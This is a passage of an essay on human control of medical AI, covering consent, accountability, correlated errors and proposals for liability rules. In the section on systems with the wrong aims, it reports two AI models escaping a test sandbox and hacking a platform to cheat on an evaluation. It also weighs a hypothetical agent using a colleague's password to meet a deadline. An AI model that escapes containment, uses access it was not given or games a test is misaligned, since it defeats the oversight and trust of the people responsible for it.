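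All this assumes the patient knew what she was giving up. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. Telling her only that some people prefer a human would not adequately explain the difference between 70 and 90 per cent. The hospital should also tell her whether those figures hold for patients like her.

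### The doctor's freedom and the patient's

Doctors who defend human control often appeal to autonomy, but the autonomy at stake may be their own rather than their patients'. A radiologist may reasonably want to keep using a skill that took her a decade to learn, but that wish cannot justify much if her patients bear the resulting errors. Ten wrong decisions in every 1,000 is a lot to impose on patients for the sake of a doctor's job satisfaction.

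In Ms B's case, the two kinds of autonomy conflicted. Her doctors had sincere professional objections to her decision, but the court did not let these override it. A similar conflict could arise over AI. Suppose a patient has read about the program's record and asks the hospital to follow its answer even if the radiologist disagrees. Respect for the patient's choice would then favor following the program, but Italy's rule that doctors always make the medical decision would seem to prevent the hospital from agreeing.

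Professional freedom sometimes protects patients. A doctor who can contradict an insurer's software, or refuse to work at the pace her manager sets, may be the only person involved who is free to take the patient's side. This supports giving her the power to object and demand a second look, but it doesn't justify her overruling a more accurate program when neither the patient nor the evidence supports her decision.

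Doctors can confuse their own preferences with their patients' by asking for consent at the wrong moment. A radiologist who dislikes the AI program and hands every patient a form agreeing to do without it is presenting her own preference as theirs. The signed forms would be better evidence of what patients want if some patients refused to sign and had the program used on their scans.

### Owning the outcome

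*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, doctors at the University of Virginia and Harvard. They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some kinds of diagnosis, but they want clinicians to keep deciding what to do next. They argue that this decision has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Patients often have several illnesses, or goals that no trial measured. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and somebody has to be accountable for deviating.

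Suppose an 84-year-old woman with a weak heart has a small lung tumour. The program correctly identifies it on her scan and recommends surgery, which gives patients with such tumours the best average chance of living five years. She is more afraid of spending her last good months in hospital than of dying at 87. If her doctor agrees to leave the tumour alone, the result may be better by her own standard, even though a hospital that measures five-year survival will record it as poorer.

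The argument therefore justifies a large loss on the hospital's measure as long as the patient has chosen it, but it doesn't justify a less accurate diagnosis, because she needs an accurate one before she can decide anything. This fits well with having the program read the scan and a doctor discuss the result.

It is less clear why the doctor must be responsible for the decision if the patient is able to make it. Parsons and Rodman reply that a clinician who expects to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again will think about preserving the relationship. This is plausible, but having something to lose can also lead to worse decisions, as when a doctor orders a needless test for fear of a lawsuit. Doctors may also have less to lose than this argument suggests, because an NHS hospital normally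 pays the damages rather than its employee. To test whether accountable doctors choose better treatments, researchers could ask patients a year later whether they regret the choice.

Parsons and Rodman write that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome. Many workplaces would fail this condition. For example, the insurer's reviewer with three minutes for each refusal has a stake in the outcome but does not reason about the decision.

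### When handing over a choice is a relief

The philosopher John Danaher thinks people sometimes take on too much responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. Robert Sparrow treated such gaps as a reason not to use autonomous weapons, but Danaher argues that we should welcome them in some other decisions.

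Danaher has in mind tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients, aged 50 and 80, owes each of them her help. Whichever she saves, she has failed the other, and a good argument for her choice won't remove her sense of having wronged someone. He describes three ways to cope. People can pretend that the choice was not tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt and blame.

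Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden. Danaher's example is social media moderators, who look at horrific posts so that other users don't have to. He assumes that present-day machines feel no distress, so giving the choice to a machine removes the burden. But this works only if everyone accepts that nobody is to blame for how the machine resolved the conflict. If the family of the patient who died can trace the decision back to the doctor, she is no better off.

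One objection is that somebody chose to use the machine. Danaher discusses the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that hospital managers who delegate a decision about resources remain responsible for the result. Danaher compares the managers to two farmers who cannot agree how to divide a field and go to an arbitrator. Choosing an arbitrator can be reasonable however he divides the field. The comparison is helpful, but it fails when the decision is biased. The farmers could blame an arbitrator who took a bribe, but if a machine were biased, they could blame only the people who chose or built it.

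Danaher's view of delegation also contains a tension. He would delegate only to a reliable system that takes account of the moral trade-offs, but he thinks it may sometimes be better if nobody can see how it weighs them. It is hard to be confident that an opaque system is weighing the right things. The 80-year-old's family would also have a strong claim to know whether the system had counted his age against him. But Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, so a hospital could publish the rule it had adopted and still spare the doctor on duty from applying it alone.

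Danaher's argument doesn't change the radiologist's position, because whether a spot is a tumour is a question of fact. It matters for the decisions that Parsons and Rodman most want to keep with doctors. If he is right, human control over those decisions harms the person who has to make them, and survival figures don't measure that harm.

### The same mistake everywhere

Another argument for human control is that results are what matter, but an average is not a good enough measure of them. Suppose a well-qualified woman applies to ten employers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). If all ten use the same program and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in ten, even though the error rate per application is the same.

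People could do better than software on this measure even if they were less accurate. If human recruiters wrongly rejected 30 per cent of good applicants, but made their mistakes independently, only about six good applicants in a million would be rejected by all ten employers. The argument's weakness is that it assumes independent mistakes. Recruiters share prejudices, and the people and software behind the Minab strike may have relied on the same old images. Employers could also avoid the problem by using ten different programs, if those programs made different mistakes.

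Human approval is a poor defence against a repeated error when each person sees one case at a time. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system that could show money missing when it wasn't. People prosecuted and judged every case. The pattern became much harder to deny when 555 claimants sued together, and in 2019 the High Court found that faults in the software could have caused the shortfalls.

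A hospital can estimate what such insurance is worth. Let C be the number of correct decisions that the human check costs in a normal year, F the probability of a widespread failure that year, N the number of additional errors the failure would cause, and S the share of those that the check would put right. The check is worth keeping on these grounds if

C < F × S × N

Suppose a group of hospitals reads 100,000 scans a year. At the radiologist's rate of ten lost decisions per 1,000, C is 1,000 lost decisions a year. If a faulty update would cause 10,000 errors over the year and the radiologists would correct half of them, the check saves more decisions than it loses, on average, when the chance of such a failure is more than one in five. But if the hospitals also test the program every week on scans with known answers, they might find the fault after 400 errors. The radiologists would then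 save at most 200 decisions, so the check would lose more than it saved even if the failure were certain.

This comparison counts every error as equally bad, and it ignores the other things radiologists do, such as supplying the labelled images that Froomkin and colleagues worry about losing. Still, it suggests that regular testing is often a better safeguard than having a radiologist sign every report. But testing works only if the program behaves the same way in the test as it does in clinical use.

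### Systems with the wrong aims

A system that pursues the wrong aim may score well without doing its task well. *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Had nobody noticed, the cheating could have counted as good performance. In a case like this, choosing human control over a higher score sacrifices no real performance.

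In September Microsoft AI published the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft of rules for its own models that ranks human control above capability. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) explains that models must also stay within the bounds operators set and never resist correction or shutdown, and that any AI they delegate work to must honour shutdown instructions too. Microsoft plans to revise the draft after a public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

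An AI agent might have to send out 500 scan reports by Friday, each with a doctor's approval. The doctor is ill, and the agent finds her password in a shared file. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent must miss the deadline rather than use the password. The hospital can see the delay and fix it by calling in another doctor, whereas an agent that learns to use other people's passwords could do damage anywhere it works. The rule is harder to defend if a patient will die tonight unless somebody acts and nobody with authority answers the phone. A nurse who broke a rule to save that patient might deserve praise. The hospital can write some emergency exceptions in advance, but it won't foresee every case, so a strict rule will occasionally lead to a death that a trustworthy agent would have prevented. Accepting those deaths makes sense only while people cannot tell which agents are trustworthy.

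On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one whose aims are exactly what its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

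Taken literally, this sets no limit on what people should give up to stay in charge. The same post credits AI with helping to find treatments for diseases, so never building a stronger system could lead to a great many deaths that it would have prevented. The best defence is that a loss of control might be permanent, while a society that waits can still change its mind. That defence is much more persuasive for a delay than for a permanent refusal. Anthropic has made the smaller sacrifice of a delay, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

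Neither company's statement gives much support to requiring a radiologist to approve every scan. Both describe control as the power to set limits on AI systems, correct them and shut them down. A program that can only output "recall" or "clear" poses little threat to that power. A hospital could let it clear low-risk scans alone and still keep control in this sense, as long as someone had the authority to switch it off and the hospital employed enough radiologists to take over the next morning.

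## Could liability rules let people keep the final say at a lower cost?

In the running example, leaving the final say with the radiologist creates two problems. She may be held liable for a careful decision that turns out to be wrong, and her mistaken overrides leave some patients worse off. Liability rules can remove much of the first problem. They can reduce the second only if whoever pays for the mistakes can also influence how often people override the program, and the hospital usually has that influence.

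A new rule can easily help one party at another's expense, so each proposal has to face the same four tests:

- Does the injured patient get compensation?
- Can the doctor disagree with the program without fear of being sued?
- Does the maker have a reason to improve the program?
- Does the performance standard stay high?

### What American doctors asked for in 2026

In June the American Medical Association (AMA) decided to campaign for laws on AI that works autonomously or semi-autonomously in healthcare, for example in diagnosis or prescribing. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, lists the conditions that the tools must work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician", have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective, and be subject to the relevant rules, including those on liability. The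 AMA said in its press release that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker".

The policy began in Texas, where the state medical association opposes using AI as an independent diagnostic tool. Philip Bernard, who chairs the association's committee on AI, predicts that replacing doctors' decisions with AI would lead to "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship" (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). His concern would remain even if the AI were more accurate than doctors.

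In November the AMA called for the legal shield described earlier, which would protect doctors when AI used as intended harms their patients. As Bettelheim reports, it wants those patients to claim against the makers and vendors, and possibly against health systems that require the tool, instead of suing the doctor for malpractice. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The same month, AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announced the association's policy that AI should not hold a medical licence.

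The wish to limit doctors' liability was older. The AMA had already included it in its AI principles of 2023.

### Whether the demands conflict

Under the June policy, a doctor directs the AI as a safeguard for patients. If the November policy protects the doctor from liability when the AI is wrong, she has less reason to check it. Patients would rely on her supervision but have no claim against her if she supervised badly. Doctors would also keep their authority, and the fees that go with it, while somebody else paid for the mistakes.

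Some of the medical profession's own bodies have tied responsibility more closely to control. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US medical licensing authorities, published principles that would make doctors solely liable for harm from AI tools, according to the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld in Law360, who objected that liability should be shared. But a speaker on an AMA panel, quoted by Medical Economics, said that doctors who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

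The demands are easier to reconcile if directing a treatment doesn't mean guaranteeing everything used in it. A doctor chooses a drug and its dose, but nobody expects her to pay if the factory contaminated the batch. AI can also fail in ways a doctor can't see. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to verify. Vaidya reports that the AMA's issue brief on liability argues that doctors shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when others control much of how it is developed and deployed.

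This is a good argument for errors the doctor could not have caught, but not for missing a tumour that is plainly visible on the scan, because she is there to catch such errors. Ordinary negligence law already distinguishes between the two, since a doctor who reasonably relies on a tool has not been careless. The AMA's shield would therefore either spare careful doctors the expense of proving their case, which has some value, or also protect some careless doctors, depending on what "as intended" means. If the maker's instructions require the doctor to confirm every result independently, a doctor who accepts a wrong "clear" may lose the protection.

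The liability shield also does little to protect doctors who override the AI. When a radiologist rejects a correct flag, the AI product hasn't injured anyone, so a law worded like the AMA's demand would seem to leave her open to liability. She would be legally safer agreeing with the program, which conflicts with the AMA's aim of having doctors direct it.

Two studies offer some evidence on whether doctors take less care when they face less liability. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue over their treatment but their families could. Immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. By contrast, Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that patient safety in hospitals generally got worse after five states limited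 damages for pain and suffering. Both studies concern ordinary medicine, and neither separates the doctor's liability from the hospital's. But they suggest that a legislature should be more cautious about reducing what hospitals owe than about sparing doctors a lawsuit, provided that somebody still has to pay for bad care.

### When the employer makes the tool compulsory

The AMA's case is strongest when the doctor did not choose the tool. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a hospital nurse who uses a program to detect early signs of sepsis. The program scans 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts her if the estimated risk is 25 per cent or more. Before the hospital introduced it, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler calculator.

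Suppose the program puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20 per cent, which is too low to trigger an alert, and he turns out to have it. The nurse had no alert to override and did nothing wrong unless the patient looked obviously ill. A rule that made the hospital pay would put the cost on the party that chose the program and could have asked for a lower threshold.

Under an earlier AMA policy, reproduced in Nashville Medical News, whoever requires the use of AI "must be assigned all applicable liability". That is too broad if a hospital requires radiologists to consult a program but lets them reject its findings, because they still make the decision. If a radiologist dismisses a correct flag without looking at the scan, the requirement to use the program did not cause the error. But a hospital that orders her to follow every flag has taken the final say and should bear the liability that goes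 with it.

A hospital could also avoid such a rule by calling its program "recommended" while giving each radiologist more scans than anyone could finish without it. To prevent this, a court would have to consider the workload as well as the wording of the policy.

### Six other proposals

The AMA's shield is one of many possible changes. The main alternatives do very differently on the four tests:

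| Proposal | Compensation for the patient | Freedom to disagree | Maker's reason to improve | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for following an endorsed program | Little | Less than now | Strong until endorsement | Rises only if the program beats its users |
| Protection for recorded overrides | Little | More than now | Little change | Depends on which overrides it covers |
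| Common enterprise | Yes | Depends on the doctor's share | Some | Probably rises |
| Strict liability of the deployer | Yes | Greatest for those who override well | Works through the price | Rises if the rule covers every wrong decision |
| No-fault fund | Yes, for avoidable harm | Yes | Only if charges follow errors | Uncertain |
| Indemnities and insurance | More certain, but no easier to win | Little change | Strong if the maker bears the cost | Depends on good data |

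### A safe harbour for following an endorsed program

A safe harbour is a rule that treats anyone who meets certain conditions as having taken reasonable care. For instance, Parliament could say that a radiologist is not negligent if she follows a program that NICE has endorsed for the kind of patient she is assessing. She would no longer depend on the maker's view of the program's intended use.

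The rule would push radiologists to agree with the AI. If the radiologist who was right in 25 of her 60 overrides stopped overriding, her total would rise from 890 correct decisions to 900, but a better colleague who did the same would fall from 910 to 900. The rule would also discourage the meaningful human review that Froomkin and colleagues want the standard of care to require, since a doctor who knows that agreement protects her has little reason to do it.

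Patients could also lose, because a rule that declares the radiologist faultless removes the vicarious liability claim against the hospital. Parliament would need to say expressly that the hospital still has to pay. The maker would work hard to win the endorsement but could relax afterwards, unless the endorsement expired after a set time or lapsed with each major update.

Experience with safe harbours for clinical guidelines is discouraging. In the 1990s Maine let doctors in four specialties, including radiology, use official guidelines as a defence to malpractice claims, but they hardly ever did. Doctors might use a safe harbour for AI more often, because it is easier to produce a record of accepting the program's answer than to prove they followed a long guideline. Both this and the expected effect on overrides are predictions.

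### Protection for an override with reasons

The opposite approach is to protect the doctor who disagrees, as long as she does so properly. Company law has a model for this in the business judgment rule, under which American courts do not hold directors liable for an informed decision made in good faith, however badly it turns out. The directors in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) lost that protection because they had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement.

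A medical version might require a radiologist to record her own reading before seeing the program's answer, look again if the two differ, and write down a specific reason if she still rejects the program's answer. A court would then ask whether she had done these things honestly, rather than whether her reason was right.

The mock-juror experiments give this proposal some support, since participants blamed a radiologist less when she had read the scan twice. But the experiments only measured blame, and nobody has shown that writing down a reason makes an override more likely to be correct. Doctors might paste in a stock reason or have an AI write one.

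The rule would work better if it covered only certain kinds of reason. In the earlier example, the radiologist's total rose from 890 to 912 when the hospital allowed only overrides based on evidence the program lacked. A law could encourage the same restraint by protecting only those overrides. A legislature could not know these figures in advance, but a hospital that kept records could calculate them and tell its radiologists which reasons tend to lead to correct overrides.

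This proposal would not help a patient whose doctor took care but still made a mistake. It would also block some claims that now succeed, because a doctor can honestly hold a poor reason and record it neatly. It therefore needs to be paired with another source of compensation.

### Doctor, hospital and maker as one enterprise

The law professor David Vladeck proposed common enterprise liability in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), mainly with self-driving cars in mind. If an autonomous machine caused harm that nobody could trace to a particular failure, the companies that built it would be jointly liable, and the victim would not need to show which was to blame. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019) considered the idea for medicine in the AMA's ethics journal. A version for the radiologist's patient would make the hospital, and perhaps the radiologist, liable along with the maker.

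Joint liability means the patient can recover the full damages from any member of the group. This protects her if a small software company has gone out of business, and it stops the defendants from escaping liability by blaming one another. The members then have to divide the damages among themselves. If the radiologist's share is large, she will be afraid to disagree with the program, so a sensible version would have her pay nothing unless she was seriously at fault.

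Fixed shares create a different problem. Suppose the hospital, the maker and the radiologist's insurer each pay a third of every claim. The hospital could spend £30,000 a year on extra readings that would prevent £60,000 in claims, but it would save only its own third, £20,000, so it would lose money. The maker has the same weak incentive to fix its program.

Dividing the bill according to fault would restore the incentives, but it would also bring back disputes over who did what. The patient, though, would not have to wait for those disputes to be settled. No health system has tried this arrangement for AI, and the case for it is based on reasoning about incentives.

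### Making the deployer pay without proof of fault

Under strict liability of the deployer, the hospital would pay for the harm from a wrong decision even if nobody had been careless. Suppose the average error does £5,000 of harm, with most errors doing little and a few doing a great deal. Over 1,000 scans, accepting every answer from the program would cost the hospital £500,000 in compensation. The weaker radiologist's overrides would raise this to £550,000, and the better one's would reduce it to £450,000. The hospital would therefore have a financial reason to encourage the better radiologist's overrides and restrain the weaker one's, and no court would need to decide whether any single override was careless.

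The incentives depend on which errors the law covers. Under a law that covered only harm from the AI's own mistakes, the hospital would have to pay, even without fault, for 100 errors if the radiologist accepted every answer, but for none if she worked without the program. It would therefore do best to switch the program off, although she would then make 300 errors. The hospital would still be liable for careless human errors, but most of the 300 might not be careless. In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for something close to this narrower rule. It wanted operators of high-risk AI to be strictly liable for harm the AI caused, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury.

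A hospital that pays for every error also has a reason to buy a better program. If a rival product made 80 errors per 1,000 scans instead of 100, it would save the hospital £100,000, or £100 a scan. Its maker could charge up to £100 more per scan, so makers would gain from improving their programs even if patients never sued them. But the hospital has to know the error rates before it buys, which is a good reason to support the AMA's demand that makers disclose performance data.

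The same law could bar patients from suing the radiologist personally, since the hospital would already have paid. She could then disagree with the AI without fear of a lawsuit. But she might still fear her manager, who would see every failed override as an expense. A manager who judged her on one expensive mistake and ignored the cases where her overrides were right would put her back under pressure to agree with the AI.

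Strict liability would be expensive, and small clinics would need insurance to cover the cost. It would also require a workable definition of a wrong decision, since some tumours are invisible on the day of the scan. Most of the expected benefits are predictions from economic theory. Hospital safety declined after states limited damages, which is consistent with those predictions. But the decline came from a change in how much hospitals paid, and they still paid only when somebody was at fault.

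### Making it easier to claim against developers

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a milder approach, the AI Liability Directive, but European legislators later abandoned it. The directive would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier to prove a case. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that it did, though the defendant could have tried to rebut this.

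The proposal would have done little for the radiologist's patient. Its preamble excluded cases in which AI only informed or advised a person who then made the decision, on the ground that the harm is no harder to trace than it would be without AI. That overlooks how hard it is for the patient to show whether the program gave the radiologist good advice. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The new Product Liability Directive offers similar help with evidence, but only in claims about defective products.

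The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would make developers of advanced AI liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One Republican backed the draft, which had not become law by early December 2026. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

This rule suits an AI agent that does something nobody asked for, such as cancelling a patient's appointment. It fits the scan less well, because the hospital asked for an answer and got a wrong one, and a court might not call that an unintended action. The program might also be too specialised to count as advanced AI. If the rule did apply, it would give the developer a strong reason to improve the program, but its effect on doctors is uncertain. A developer who had to pay for wrong answers might insist that a doctor check every answer, and then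 blame her for the errors she missed.

### Paying patients from a fund

No-fault compensation pays injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was to blame. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. A public body pays people injured by medical treatment, and in return they give up the right to sue for ordinary damages. Sweden also compensates many injured patients on a no-fault basis.

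Such schemes still need a test for deciding whom to pay, because medicine cannot cure everyone. Sweden's test is, roughly, whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. A scheme for AI could apply the same test but assume that the specialist had the program. This resembles Abbott's test, which would hold people liable for mistakes a computer would not have made, except that nobody has to be blamed. As programs improved, the standard for payment could rise without giving the radiologist a reason to fear it.

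A maker's incentive to reduce errors depends on how the scheme raises its money. Suppose hospitals use a program on 100,000 scans a year, and 40 patients suffer avoidable harm of £50,000 each. The fund needs £2 million, or £20 a scan. If the charge is £20 for every program, a maker gains nothing by halving its program's errors. If the charge depends on each program's record, halving the errors reduces it to £10, which gives hospitals a reason to prefer that program.

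The Nordic countries and New Zealand provide evidence that no-fault schemes can compensate injured patients without a lawsuit. They provide much less evidence about whether hospitals keep performing well under such schemes, because their hospitals differ from other countries' in many ways. It is also unproven whether doctors who face no lawsuit would override AI more wisely or just more often.

### Moving the cost by contract

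Hospitals and makers can decide by contract who bears the losses, without waiting for legislators. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover another's losses, so a maker might agree to repay whatever a hospital has to pay because of the program's errors. But a maker with a popular product can instead require the hospital or the doctor to cover the maker's losses, even though neither can fix the software. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework of October 2026 targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

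The small print can greatly reduce an indemnity's value. If it limits the maker's payments to a year's licence fee of £20,000, and a patient wins £50,000, the hospital must pay the other £30,000. An indemnity from a company with no money is worth even less, which explains why the AMA wants AI companies to carry insurance. Even a generous indemnity does not help the patient prove her case, because it only determines who bears the loss after she has won.

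Insurance could improve results if insurers charged less for safer practices. After anaesthetists at Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted stricter monitoring in the 1980s and had fewer serious accidents, their insurer reduced their premiums. An insurer could charge a hospital less if its radiologists recorded their own readings before seeing the AI's, or if their overrides had a good record.

Insurers need data to set such prices, and the parties disagree about who should collect the data. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Insurers also dislike losses that arrive all at once, and a faulty update could produce thousands of claims in a year, compared with a few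 from one tired radiologist. Doctors therefore cannot assume that an existing policy covers AI, and AuntMinnie reports that Price and colleagues advise them to check with their malpractice insurers.

### One missed tumour under each rule

Suppose the radiologist reads a scan as clear and records her view. The program then flags a spot. She looks again, finds the same spot on a scan from three years earlier, writes that it has not changed, and signs the report. It is a tumour, and the delay does £50,000 worth of harm. In a second version of the case, the program calls the scan clear and she reasonably agrees. The same patient might be paid by very different people:

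| Rule | She rejects a correct flag | She accepts a wrong "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law today | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| Safe harbour for following | Probably nobody | Nobody, unless the law makes the hospital pay |
| Protection for recorded overrides | Nobody, unless the law makes the hospital pay | Probably nobody |
| Common enterprise | Hospital, maker and her insurer | Hospital, maker and her insurer |
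| Strict liability of the hospital | Hospital | Hospital, which may recover the money from the maker |
| No-fault fund | Fund, if the harm was avoidable | Fund, if the harm was avoidable |

Under today's law, the radiologist would probably win the first case, because she looked twice and had a respectable reason. She might still spend two years defending herself and order an extra scan the next time she disagrees with a flag. The hospital and the maker would have little financial reason to change anything. A safe harbour would lead her to follow the program. With protection for recorded overrides, she would carry on as before, which is good for patients only if most of her overrides are right.

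Under common enterprise liability, a maker would pay part of the damages even though its program had given the correct answer. That seems unfair, but it could be useful if the maker responded by showing more clearly why the program had flagged the spot. The maker could also respond by forbidding overrides in its contracts.

Strict liability would give the hospital a reason to look beyond this one scan. It might find that its radiologists had dismissed 50 flags in the past two years because the spot had not changed, and that they had been right about only ten. The hospital could then require a second reader whenever a radiologist gave that reason, and leave radiologists free to override on other grounds. A national fund could look for the same pattern across every hospital, and would find it sooner.

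In the second version, the hospital would try to recover the £50,000 from the maker. If the hospital had a good indemnity, the maker would have a reason to train the program on tumours like this one, but someone at the hospital would still have to send the maker the scan.
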